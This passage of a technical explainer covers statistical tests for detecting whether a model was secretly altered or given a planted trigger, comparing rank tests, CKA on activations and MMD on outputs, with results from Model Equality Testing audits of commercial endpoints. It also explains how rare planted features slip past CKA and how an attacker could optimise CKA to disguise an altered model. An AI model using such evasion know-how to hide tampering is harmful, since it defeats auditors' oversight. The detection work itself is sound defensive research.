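Outlier runs, like the two that Van der Wal and colleagues saw at their largest model size, can make the t-test raise false alarms or miss real differences. Suppose one honest run in ten goes badly wrong and lands very far from the rest. The chance that the suspect is such a run while all nine references are healthy is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%. The t-test then gives a tiny p-value, so its false-alarm rate stays near 4% even if the tester requires p ≤ 0.001. The rank test's false-alarm rate still stays within the threshold the tester sets.

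If the bad run is among the references instead, it hides alterations by inflating the references' standard deviation. Suppose eight references have a standard deviation of 1 and a ninth lies 10 away from their mean. The standard deviation of all nine is about 3.5, so a suspect that lies 7 away from the mean of the eight healthy runs would pass, even though that is seven times their standard deviation.

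Milder departures from normality matter too. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* warns that skewed or heavy-tailed scores considerably raise this t-test's false-alarm rate when there are 20 or fewer controls. A tester with so few models can't properly check for skew or heavy tails. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) checks the normality of its null distribution, the correlation between the outputs of independently initialised models, on about 2,500 pairs. But those models were untrained and took almost no compute to make, and the normality of their correlations is little evidence of how often a full training run goes wrong.

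The rank test seems the better default when the tester can train 19 reference models. With fewer, only the t-test can reject at 5%, but the accuracy of its p-value depends on normality far out in the tails, where nine models provide no evidence.

### Why the model is the unit of analysis

In every formula above, n counts models. A tester can draw a million answers from the suspect in an afternoon, but those answers all come from one run of the recipe. If σ² is the variance of a score between runs and τ² the variance of a single answer within a run, the average over m independent answers from one model has variance

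σ² + τ²/m.

More answers shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

Suppose two honest retrains differ slightly by chance, so that one recommends a brand in 4% of its answers and the other in 5%. With 1,000 answers from each, the difference is about one standard error, which is unremarkable. With a million answers from each, it is 34 standard errors, and a test that treats answers as the unit of analysis gives a p-value of practically zero. As in the comparison of two BERT runs, the models differ even though the recipe is the same, so collecting more answers makes a false accusation more likely.

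Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, which is what a scientist measures. A model's training corresponds to the treatment, so the model is the experimental unit and each answer is an observational unit. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22% replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

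The choice of test questions adds a second source of chance. Sellam and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained from scratch on text with swapped pronouns against 25 that only received extra training on it. The two groups' average bias correlations differed by 0.064. When they allowed for chance in both the seeds and the 60 occupations, p was 0.132. Allowing only for the seeds gave 0.005, and allowing only for the occupations gave 0.053.

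The retraining test avoids this second problem because every model answers the same probe set. Sharing the questions makes the scores dependent but leaves them exchangeable. A rejection then means the suspect is unusual on these particular questions, which is enough to reject H₀. The tester has to collect the same number of answers from every model, with the same sampling settings. If the references gave a million answers each and the suspect only a thousand, the suspect's score would be noisier and would be extreme too often.

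It is also a mistake to treat pairwise distances as independent. Nineteen references and a suspect give 190 distances, but the 19 that involve the suspect all increase together if the suspect is slightly unusual. In the invented example, each distance was the sum of two numbers, one for each model. The number was 0.20 for the suspect and between 0.07 and 0.16 for each reference. If honest models' numbers vary independently, two distances that share a model have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the numbers also follow a bell curve, and a tester compares the average of the suspect's 19 distances with the average of the 171 distances among references, treating all 190 as independent. At a nominal 5% level, this test would reject about half of all honest suspects. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole samples, also assumes independent observations, so it has the same problem. The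 rank test avoids it by reducing the distances to one score per model before comparing them.

### Several layers, metrics or probe sets

A tester usually has more than one distance to choose from, because a network may have dozens of layers and there are many possible probe sets. Running ten independent tests at the 5% level gives a 40% chance that at least one rejects a suspect that comes from the same distribution as the retrains.

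The procedure avoids this problem by requiring the tester to fix one distance and one probe set beforehand. If the tester chooses them after looking at the suspect's answers, the p-value is invalid, even if it is computed on fresh questions. Every model has quirks, including one drawn from the same distribution as the references. If the tester notices that the suspect recommends a certain brand unusually often, a thousand new shopping questions will show the same preference, because it is a property of the model. The comparison is unfair because the tester did not choose the test around any reference's quirks. A search for quirks is valid only if the tester can automate it, run it with each of the n + 1 models in the suspect's place, and rank the models by the strength of what it finds.

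The tester can also use the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of K metrics at level α/K. The rank test then needs many references because of the floor on its p-value. With ten metrics and an overall level of 5%, it can reject only if p ≤ 0.005 on at least one metric, which requires at least 199 references.

Ranking the models by their largest standardised score avoids that expense. Let Tᵢₖ be model i's score on metric k, and let mₖ and sₖ be the mean and standard deviation of that metric over all n + 1 models. Each model gets

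Uᵢ = maxₖ (Tᵢₖ − mₖ)/sₖ,

and the tester ranks the suspect's U among the others. Dividing by sₖ keeps a metric with large units from dominating. There is only one p-value, its floor is still 1/(n + 1), and it is valid however the metrics are correlated.

The tester has to include the suspect when computing mₖ and sₖ, for the reason Kuchibhotla's centring example illustrates. If the tester standardises by 19 references alone, no reference can score above 18/√19, or about 4.1, while the suspect's score has no upper limit. With enough independent metrics, an honest suspect would then almost always score highest.

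Adding metrics can still reduce power, because each reference also gets more chances to look extreme. Suppose an alteration shifts one of ten independent, normally distributed metrics by three standard deviations. With 19 references, the power at the 5% level would be about 85% if the tester had chosen that metric alone. Ranking models by the largest of the ten lowers it to about 60%, even if the tester knows each metric's true mean and standard deviation. Estimating these from all twenty models, including the suspect, probably lowers it further, because the altered suspect inflates the standard deviation of the shifted metric. Near-duplicate metrics, such as those from neighbouring layers, reduce power less because they give the references few extra chances to look extreme.

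### Power against a given shift

Suppose honest models' scores follow a normal distribution, an alteration shifts the suspect's score upwards by δ standard deviations, and the tester treats only high scores as suspicious. The chance that the suspect beats all n references is

∫ φ(x − δ) Φ(x)ⁿ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Numerical integration gives the approximate values below. The smaller shift is about the size of the change that extra training on swapped pronouns made in BERT's bias correlation.

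| References | Level | Power, shift of 3 | Power, shift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 85% | 38% |
| 39 | 5% | 88% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| 99 | 1% | 68% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 75% | 20% |

At the 5% level, going from 19 references to 39 doubles the training cost and adds three percentage points of power against a shift of three standard deviations. Stopping at 38 would be worse than stopping at 19, with a power of about 78%, because the suspect would have to be more extreme than all 38 references instead of all 19. A 1% test needs about five times as many references as the 5% test with 19, and it still misses about a third of the suspects with the same shift.

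If the scores are normal, the t-test is more powerful than the rank test with small ensembles. With nine references, the one-sided t-test detects a shift of 3 about 83% of the time at the 5% level. With 19 references, it detects the same shift about 65% of the time at the 1% level. The rank test needs 99 references to do slightly better, so assuming normality saves about 80 retrains.

Using a score that separates altered models from honest ones more widely raises power more than adding references does. At the 5% level, power stays below 50% even with unlimited references when the shift between the two groups' scores is 1.5, but 19 references give 85% power when the shift is 3.

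## Comparing internal representations with centered kernel alignment

Each unit (neuron) in a network's layers produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. A tester who can see a model's activations can use them to compute the distance for the rank test. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns the activations of two models on the same probes into a single similarity score. CKA works well for recognising that two networks have learned much the same thing, but it can easily miss a small planted difference, because the score depends mostly on the few activation patterns that vary most across the probe set.

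### The representation matrix

To describe one layer of a model, the tester runs N probes through the model and records the activations of the layer's p units. These form a *representation matrix* X with one row per probe and one column per unit, as defined in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). In many image networks, a layer's activations form a grid, which the tester flattens into one row. A language model has separate activations for every token, so the tester must pick one token or average over all of them. Averaging weakens a feature that appears at only one token. The last token may be a better choice when looking for triggers, because in most language models its activations depend on all the text before it.

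Subtracting one retrain's matrix from another's fails for the same reason as comparing weights directly. Unit 17 in one retrain need not correspond to unit 17 in another, because reordering a layer's units, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Finding the right order for the units would not solve the problem either, because separately trained networks seem to hold much the same information but spread it over their units differently. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another that differed only in its initial weights. They connected the two with a single layer that gave each unit of the second network a weighted sum of the first network's units, plus a constant. The combined network often worked almost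 as well as the originals, and even the worst joins in one standard architecture kept 80% of the accuracy. But they cite earlier work showing that reordering the units alone cannot achieve such a match.

### How linear CKA works

CKA gets around this by comparing probes instead of units. The tester first centres X by subtracting from each column its mean over the probes. Entry (i, j) of the N × N matrix XXᵀ is then the dot product of rows i and j, which is large when the model gives probes i and j similar, strong activations. Two models can agree on which probes are alike even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Linear CKA measures that agreement:

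CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where Y is the centred matrix of the second model and ‖ ‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, but it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The score is 1 when those two matrices are proportional and 0 when every unit in one model is uncorrelated with every unit in the other.

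Rotating the activations or reordering the units does not change CKA. Either operation multiplies X by a matrix U for which UUᵀ is the identity, so (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Uniform scaling has no effect either, since it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to such stretching, because networks trained from different initial weights tend to agree on the directions in which activations vary most.

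For the retraining test, the procedure is:

1. Choose the probes and the layers before looking at the suspect.
2. Run every probe through the suspect and all the references, and record the activations at the chosen layers.
3. Centre each model's columns by that model's own means. No model's activations affect another's, so this step keeps the models exchangeable.
4. Compute CKA between the same layer of two models, and use 1 − CKA as their distance.
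5. Repeat for every pair of models, and use the distances in the rank test.

These distances can violate the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C may exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Some kinds of analysis rely on this inequality, but the rank test does not.

### Recognising the same layer in different runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initial weights. They trained ten such networks, all with the same ten-layer architecture, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For every layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer in another. A good score should be highest for the layer at the same depth.

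Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one model's activations from the other's. Several versions of *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) succeeded only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the probes. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and summarises all the correlations in one number.

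Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score with this property fails to distinguish between representations when the layer has at least as many units as there are probes. If the probes' activations are linearly independent, some invertible linear transformation turns any representation into any other, so they all get the same score. With 1,000 probes and a layer of 4,096 units, such a score therefore can't be used to compare models.

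CKA's advantage was smaller for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Every measure matched their layers reasonably well, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most.

Telling one layer from the next is also much easier than telling an honest retrain from an altered one. In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. A suspect trained on the wrong dataset could therefore look normal to a tester who compares only early layers.

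*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether CKA could match target networks of known architecture to the right one of six candidate architectures. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target tested, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high. A small change within the same architecture may therefore be hard to detect with CKA.

### Testing the measures against changes in behaviour

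Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked which measures respond to changes that matter (*sensitivity*) and ignore those that do not (*specificity*). They compared linear CKA with CCA and with the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*. To compute the latter, one scales both centred matrices to have Frobenius norm 1, rotates one to lie as close as possible to the other, and adds up the squared differences that remain. The result is

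d(X, Y) = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖ ‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 to 2. For CCA they concentrated on *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT language models that differed in their seeds. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the seventh layers of two models closer to each other than either was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. Procrustes distance could distinguish a change of layer from a change of seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

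However, CKA failed the sensitivity test. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of a BERT model and removed its *principal components*, the independent directions along which the activations vary, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the CKA distance between the altered and original layers exceeded the average distance between two models trained with different seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any components were removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

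| Measure | Components removed before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

These thresholds don't translate directly into the power of the retraining test. The damaged layer came from the same run as the original, whereas a suspect differs from the references in its seed as well as in any alteration. The rank test also depends on how much the honest models' average distances vary, not on how large they are, so a small increase can stand out if those averages are close together. CKA's failure is still discouraging for a tester looking for a subtle alteration, because most of the layer's components had to be removed before the damage exceeded ordinary seed variation.

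### The 30,480 comparisons

Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark. Within each set of models or layers, they measured the distance of every other member from the one with the best accuracy on some task. They checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
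|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT seed and layer | Positive or negative sentences | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT seed and removed components | Positive or negative sentences | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | HANS, a test designed to defeat shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
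| BERT pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image network seed and layer | CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image network seed and layer | House numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image network seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The benchmark has 30,480 examples, 3,740 from language models and 26,740 from image networks, but far fewer independent models. The last row alone accounts for 26,600 examples, all from 14 layers of the same 100 networks with 19 kinds of corruption. PWCCA has no results for the image networks because their layers had more units than there were probes.

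No measure was best in every test. CKA was slightly ahead when the layers varied and clearly behind when components were missing, while Procrustes distance was usually close to the best. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which two representations have the same directions but different amounts of spread along them. In this case, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in spread, and CCA ignores spread. CKA multiplies the squared spreads together, so the directions with the most spread dominate the result.

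The rows in which only seeds varied matter most for the retraining test. When the models shared their pre-training and differed only in fine-tuning, all three measures correlated moderately with accuracy on HANS, even though they were computed from activations on ordinary sentences, without any HANS examples. A tester may therefore sometimes detect an alteration without knowing which inputs reveal it. When the pre-training seeds differed too, the correlations were weak or close to zero. Accuracy also varied less in those experiments, so the extra seed variation may not be the only reason. Still, the pattern fits the earlier point that late tampering is easier to find when the references are trained from the suspect's own checkpoint.

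The benchmark contained no planted behaviours. Other findings also suggest that large changes in behaviour can leave CKA almost unchanged. Csiszárik and colleagues cite experiments in which a network's accuracy on old tasks fell drastically as it learned a series of new ones, while CKA stayed constant.

### Why a rare feature barely moves the score

A formula from Kornblith and colleagues shows why CKA overlooks small components. Let λᵢ be the variance of the first model's activations along its i-th principal component, and uᵢ the unit vector of the probes' positions along that component. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second model. Then

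CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

The inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures how similarly two components vary across the probes, and CKA weights its square by the product of their variances. A component with a hundredth of the largest variance therefore has very little influence on the score, however important it is to the model's behavior.

A planted behaviour can easily produce such a component. Suppose a reference and a suspect share one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1 over 1,000 probes. The suspect also has a second feature that fires at strength 5 on a single probe, whose value on the shared feature is zero. On every other probe the second feature is zero. After centring, the sums of squares are 1,000 for the shared feature and 25 − 25/1,000 = 24.975 for the second. The two features are uncorrelated, so

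CKA = 1,000² / (1,000 × √(1,000² + 24.975²)) ≈ 0.9997.

On the probe with the trigger, the second feature is five times as strong as the shared feature's standard deviation, so it could completely determine what the model does on that probe. Yet the distance 1 − CKA is only about 0.0003. If honest retrains typically have a CKA of 0.90 to 0.95 with one another, no tester would notice such a small difference.

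More generally, let r be the variance of the second, planted feature divided by that of the shared feature. If the two features are uncorrelated, CKA = 1/√(1 + r²), so for small r the distance is about r²/2, and halving the second feature's variance cuts the distance to about a quarter. The table covers cases where the second feature is stronger or fires on more of the 1,000 probes. In the cases with several triggered probes, those probes average zero on the shared feature.

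| Strength of the second feature | Probes on which it fires | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.37 |

The last two rows show the opposite problem. If a single activation is large enough, one probe can dominate the whole score.

### Outlying probes

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied this effect mathematically in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took two identical copies of a set of activations and moved one point in one copy further and further away. CKA fell towards a limit. For a point of typical size, this limit is roughly √D/N, where N is the number of probes and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 probes and 25 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.005, even though 999 of the 1,000 points have not moved.

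Such a shift does not change the network's output if the next layer's weights are insensitive to the direction in which the point moved. This is less of a problem for the retraining test than for other uses of CKA, because the null hypothesis is about the model's origin and not its behaviour. Even a harmless shift is evidence against the stated recipe if honest runs never produce it.

Outliers are more likely to reduce the test's power. Suppose honest retrains all represent one odd probe far from the rest, but in different places. That probe then accounts for most of the distance between references, and an alteration that affects other probes is hard to detect. A few probes can dominate in practice, since Davari and colleagues cite work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. A tester can look for such probes in the references and drop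 them before computing any distance to the suspect. Because dropping probes tunes the distance, the tester should preferably choose which ones to drop using models that won't take part in the ranking.

Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to raise or lower CKA without noticeably changing what a network does. An attacker who knows the probes and can train similar honest models might use this method to make an altered model look ordinary. They did not test that attack, but the possibility is a good reason to keep the probe set secret.

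### Too few probes

With few probes and many units, CKA is high even for unrelated models. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared random matrices that had nothing to do with each other. They kept the number of rows at 1,024 and raised the number of columns in one of the matrices from 10 to 250,000. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns. An approximation that Murphy and colleagues give simplifies, for two independent random matrices with p columns each, to

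CKA ≈ p / (p + N + 1).

With 4,096 columns of random numbers, the chance level is about 0.98 for 100 probes, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so their chance level is usually lower, but it can still be substantial.

Much of this bias comes from the diagonal of XXᵀ, which contains each probe's dot product with itself. These entries are positive for every model, so they make any two models look alike. *Debiased CKA* leaves them out and adjusts the centring to match. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and in experiments by Murphy and colleagues they stayed near zero for unrelated matrices of any width.

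The rank test is valid with either version of CKA, but it can lose power with ordinary CKA if the shared bias pushes all the scores towards 1 and shrinks the differences between them.

Debiasing can make CKA miss a planted feature that is rare. In the example above, the suspect's second feature fires on only one probe, so it changes only that probe's dot product with itself (before centring). Debiased CKA discards this entry, so it gives a score of exactly 1. A tester who uses debiased CKA needs at least two probes that contain the same trigger.

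Adding more probes lowers the chance level without discarding anything. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between six image models was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. It also tests a version that replaces the dot product with a *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, which can be set to emphasise small distances between probes. With a narrow kernel, scores varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset. But a stable score isn't necessarily sensitive. If one probe in a thousand contains the trigger, drawing ten times as many probes from the same source will give the same proportion, and CKA will hardly change.

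### Related to the references, or one of them

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for chance similarity by shuffling. They keep X as it is, put the rows of Y in random order and recompute the score, typically 200 times. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' activations on the same probe, so the shuffled scores show how much similarity arises by chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of them exceed, the calibrated score is

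max((CKA − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

The correction weakened some of the evidence for an earlier finding that language models' representations grow more similar to those of vision models as the language models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 matched images and texts. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a nearest-neighbour measure, which checks whether two models agree about the ten probes closest to each probe. The chance level of this measure depends on the number of neighbours and probes, not on the width of the layer.

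Shuffling the probes also gives a p-value, but for the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. The retraining test instead checks whether the suspect is less similar to the references than they are to one another.

Suppose honest retrains have CKA scores of 0.93 to 0.96 with one another, the suspect's scores with them are 0.85 to 0.88, and no shuffled score exceeds 0.10. With 200 shuffles, every pair of models, including those with the suspect, gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/201. The models have clearly learned something in common, but so would an honest model and an altered copy of it. The rank test with 19 references gives p = 0.05 because the suspect is further from the other models than any reference is. More probes or shuffles would strengthen the shuffle test's result but wouldn't help determine whether the suspect comes from the same distribution as the retrains.

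Calibrating the scores before ranking the models makes little difference either. If τ is the same for every pair and the scores stay above τ, calibration multiplies every distance by 1/(1 − τ), so the ranks don't change. This is roughly true of retrains, which all have the same width and are tested on the same probes.

Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, since a deeper network has more chances to produce a high score. Retrains have the same architecture, so the tester can compare each layer with its counterpart instead. Reporting only the best match would also hide tampering, because that match is likely to involve the layers that the tampering affected least.

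### Making the comparison more sensitive

The most direct remedy is to choose probes that might contain the trigger. In the example, CKA falls from 0.9997 to 0.41 when the second feature fires on 100 probes instead of one. A tester who suspects that a model favours a certain company could mention that company in a tenth of the probes, in different contexts. Han and colleagues found that the type of image used as a probe strongly affected how well CKA could tell architectures apart.

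The probe set still needs ordinary inputs. If every probe contains the trigger and the second feature always fires at strength 5, centring subtracts 5 from every value and the feature disappears, so CKA is exactly 1. If only half of the probes contain the trigger, CKA is about 0.16. Probes with the trigger also help only if the tester's suspicion is roughly right, so using them loses some of the retraining test's main advantage.

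Comparing layers separately can also help. In Ding and colleagues' HANS experiment, CKA had a correlation of 0.66 with differences in accuracy at the seventh layer of BERT but only 0.19 at the twelfth. A tester who used only the last layer would have missed most of the signal, and averaging over all layers would have weakened it. Since the tester usually doesn't know beforehand which layer matters, it makes sense to keep one score per layer and rank the models by their largest standardised score.

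Other distances, such as Procrustes distance, give small components more weight than CKA does. In the rare-feature example, the Procrustes distance is about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the CKA distance is 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. For small r, the Procrustes distance is about r and the CKA distance is about r²/2. Procrustes distances between honest retrains are also larger, so using them may not give the test more power, but Ding and colleagues' results suggest that Procrustes distance is worth computing alongside CKA.

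CCA does not help in the example. The suspect's activations perfectly predict the reference's only feature, so the CCA distance is zero. The nearest-neighbour measure barely changes either. The triggered probe drops out of about ten other probes' lists of ten neighbours, which lowers the average overlap from 1 to about 0.999. Like CKA, this measure spreads the effect of one probe over the whole set.

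A tester could avoid this dilution by scoring each probe separately, for instance by how far its activations lie from the model's average. In the example, the triggered probe would then stand out because it lies near the average in the reference and far from it in the suspect. But with 1,000 probes, every honest model has 1,000 chances to look unusual on at least one, so the ranking has to allow for that. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a score works on real retrains. A tester could use positive controls to check whether it detects more planted behaviours than CKA or Procrustes distance.

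## Comparing outputs with maximum mean discrepancy

A tester who can only send prompts to the suspect can compare its answers but not its activations. A language model normally samples each token from probabilities it computes, so its answers to the same prompt can vary. Each model therefore has a probability distribution over answers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two such distributions are, and the tester can estimate it from sampled answers alone.

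### Kernels and mean embeddings

A *kernel* k(x, y) measures how similar two items are. It has to equal the dot product of the two items' feature lists, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, where φ turns an item into a list of numbers. For text, a simple kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Its features are ones and zeros that record which token is at each position.

The *mean embedding* of a distribution P is the average feature list of items drawn from it, μ_P = E[φ(x)]. For the position-matching kernel, the mean embedding lists the probability of every token at every position. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

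MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) also explains the name. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in a class that the kernel determines. The function that achieves this maximum is proportional to E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)], with x drawn from P and y from Q, so it is high for answers t that are typical of P but not of Q. A tester who finds a large MMD can use this function to list the answers that contribute most to it.

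Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. In words, MMD² is how alike each model's answers are among themselves, minus how alike they are across the two models. With m answers from each model, the unbiased estimator is

(1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ)] − (2/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

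The first sum leaves out the pairs with i = j because every answer matches itself perfectly, so including them would exaggerate how alike a model's answers are. The estimate equals the true MMD² on average, so it is sometimes negative when the two distributions are close.

### A worked example and the permutation test

Suppose a tester asks two models to name a vehicle and collects three answers from each. Model A answers "red car", "red car" and "red bus". Model B answers "blue car", "blue car" and "blue bus". The kernel counts the matching words in each pair of answers.

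| Pairs compared | Matches in each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within model A | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| Within model B | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| Between the models | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5/9 |

The estimate of MMD² is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56.

The tester can use a permutation test to check whether that is more than chance. If both models have the same output distribution, it doesn't matter which three of the six answers are labelled A. There are 20 ways to choose them. The actual labelling and the one with the two models' labels swapped both give an estimate of 1.56, eight others give 0.44, and the remaining ten give −0.67. The p-value is the share of labellings with an estimate at least as large as the observed one, here 2/20 = 0.10. Three answers per model are therefore too few to reject the hypothesis of equal distributions at the 5% level, even though the two models'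 answers have no colours in common. With larger samples there are too many labellings to list, so the tester draws some of them at random.

The position-matching kernel does not account for how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. Each word has the same probability at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero. With a *characteristic* kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a finite set of possible answers, one such kernel scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer. But long answers rarely match exactly, so this kernel requires very large samples.

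Gretton and colleagues prove that tests based on a characteristic kernel eventually detect any fixed difference between two distributions, P and Q, as the samples grow. They also show that no test can guarantee this at a fixed sample size. In their example, Q picks at random from m² items drawn from P. With probability over 63%, a sample of m items from Q is equivalent to a sample from P, so no method could tell the two apart.

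### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to open-weight models through an API, and customers can't see whether a company has altered the model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check for such changes by comparing answers from the API with answers from a reference copy of the published weights.

Each of their simulated tests used 25 prompts. Each prompt contained 100 characters from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, and an instruction to continue the paragraph. The models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, which means each token was sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities. The kernel counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt matched. This is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ.

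Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of distortion on five models. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes the output. *Watermarking* nudges the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against these distortions. Power varied widely between models, as the following figures show. They include three more models tested in the same way.

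| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

When Gao and colleagues compared each model with itself, the test rejected 4% to 7% of the time, so it detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Llama-3.1 8B little or no better than chance. It also detected 16-bit weights much less often than the other distortions. The language of the prompts mattered in one comparison, where the test detected 8-bit weights 11% of the time with only English prompts and 100% with only French ones.

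The exact-match kernel did far worse. On the mixed-language prompts, it detected watermarking and quantisation only 4% to 5% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B at a low learning rate on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data, which took 42 training steps. It did so even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. This suggests that fine-tuning on one subject can detectably change a model's answers about another, which could help a tester who doesn't know what an attacker planted.

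Complete swaps were easier to detect. Gao and colleagues compared answers letter by letter because different models divide text into tokens differently. The test caught every swap between model families but was less reliable within the Llama family, where its power fell as low as 53%.

In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies. A company could reasonably run the published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an individual test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from both versions. The prompts included coding problems and chatbot questions for the smaller models. The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks AI. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. Auditing one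 endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

Gao and colleagues also used MMD to measure the distance between models. Models from the same family were usually close together, whatever their size. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

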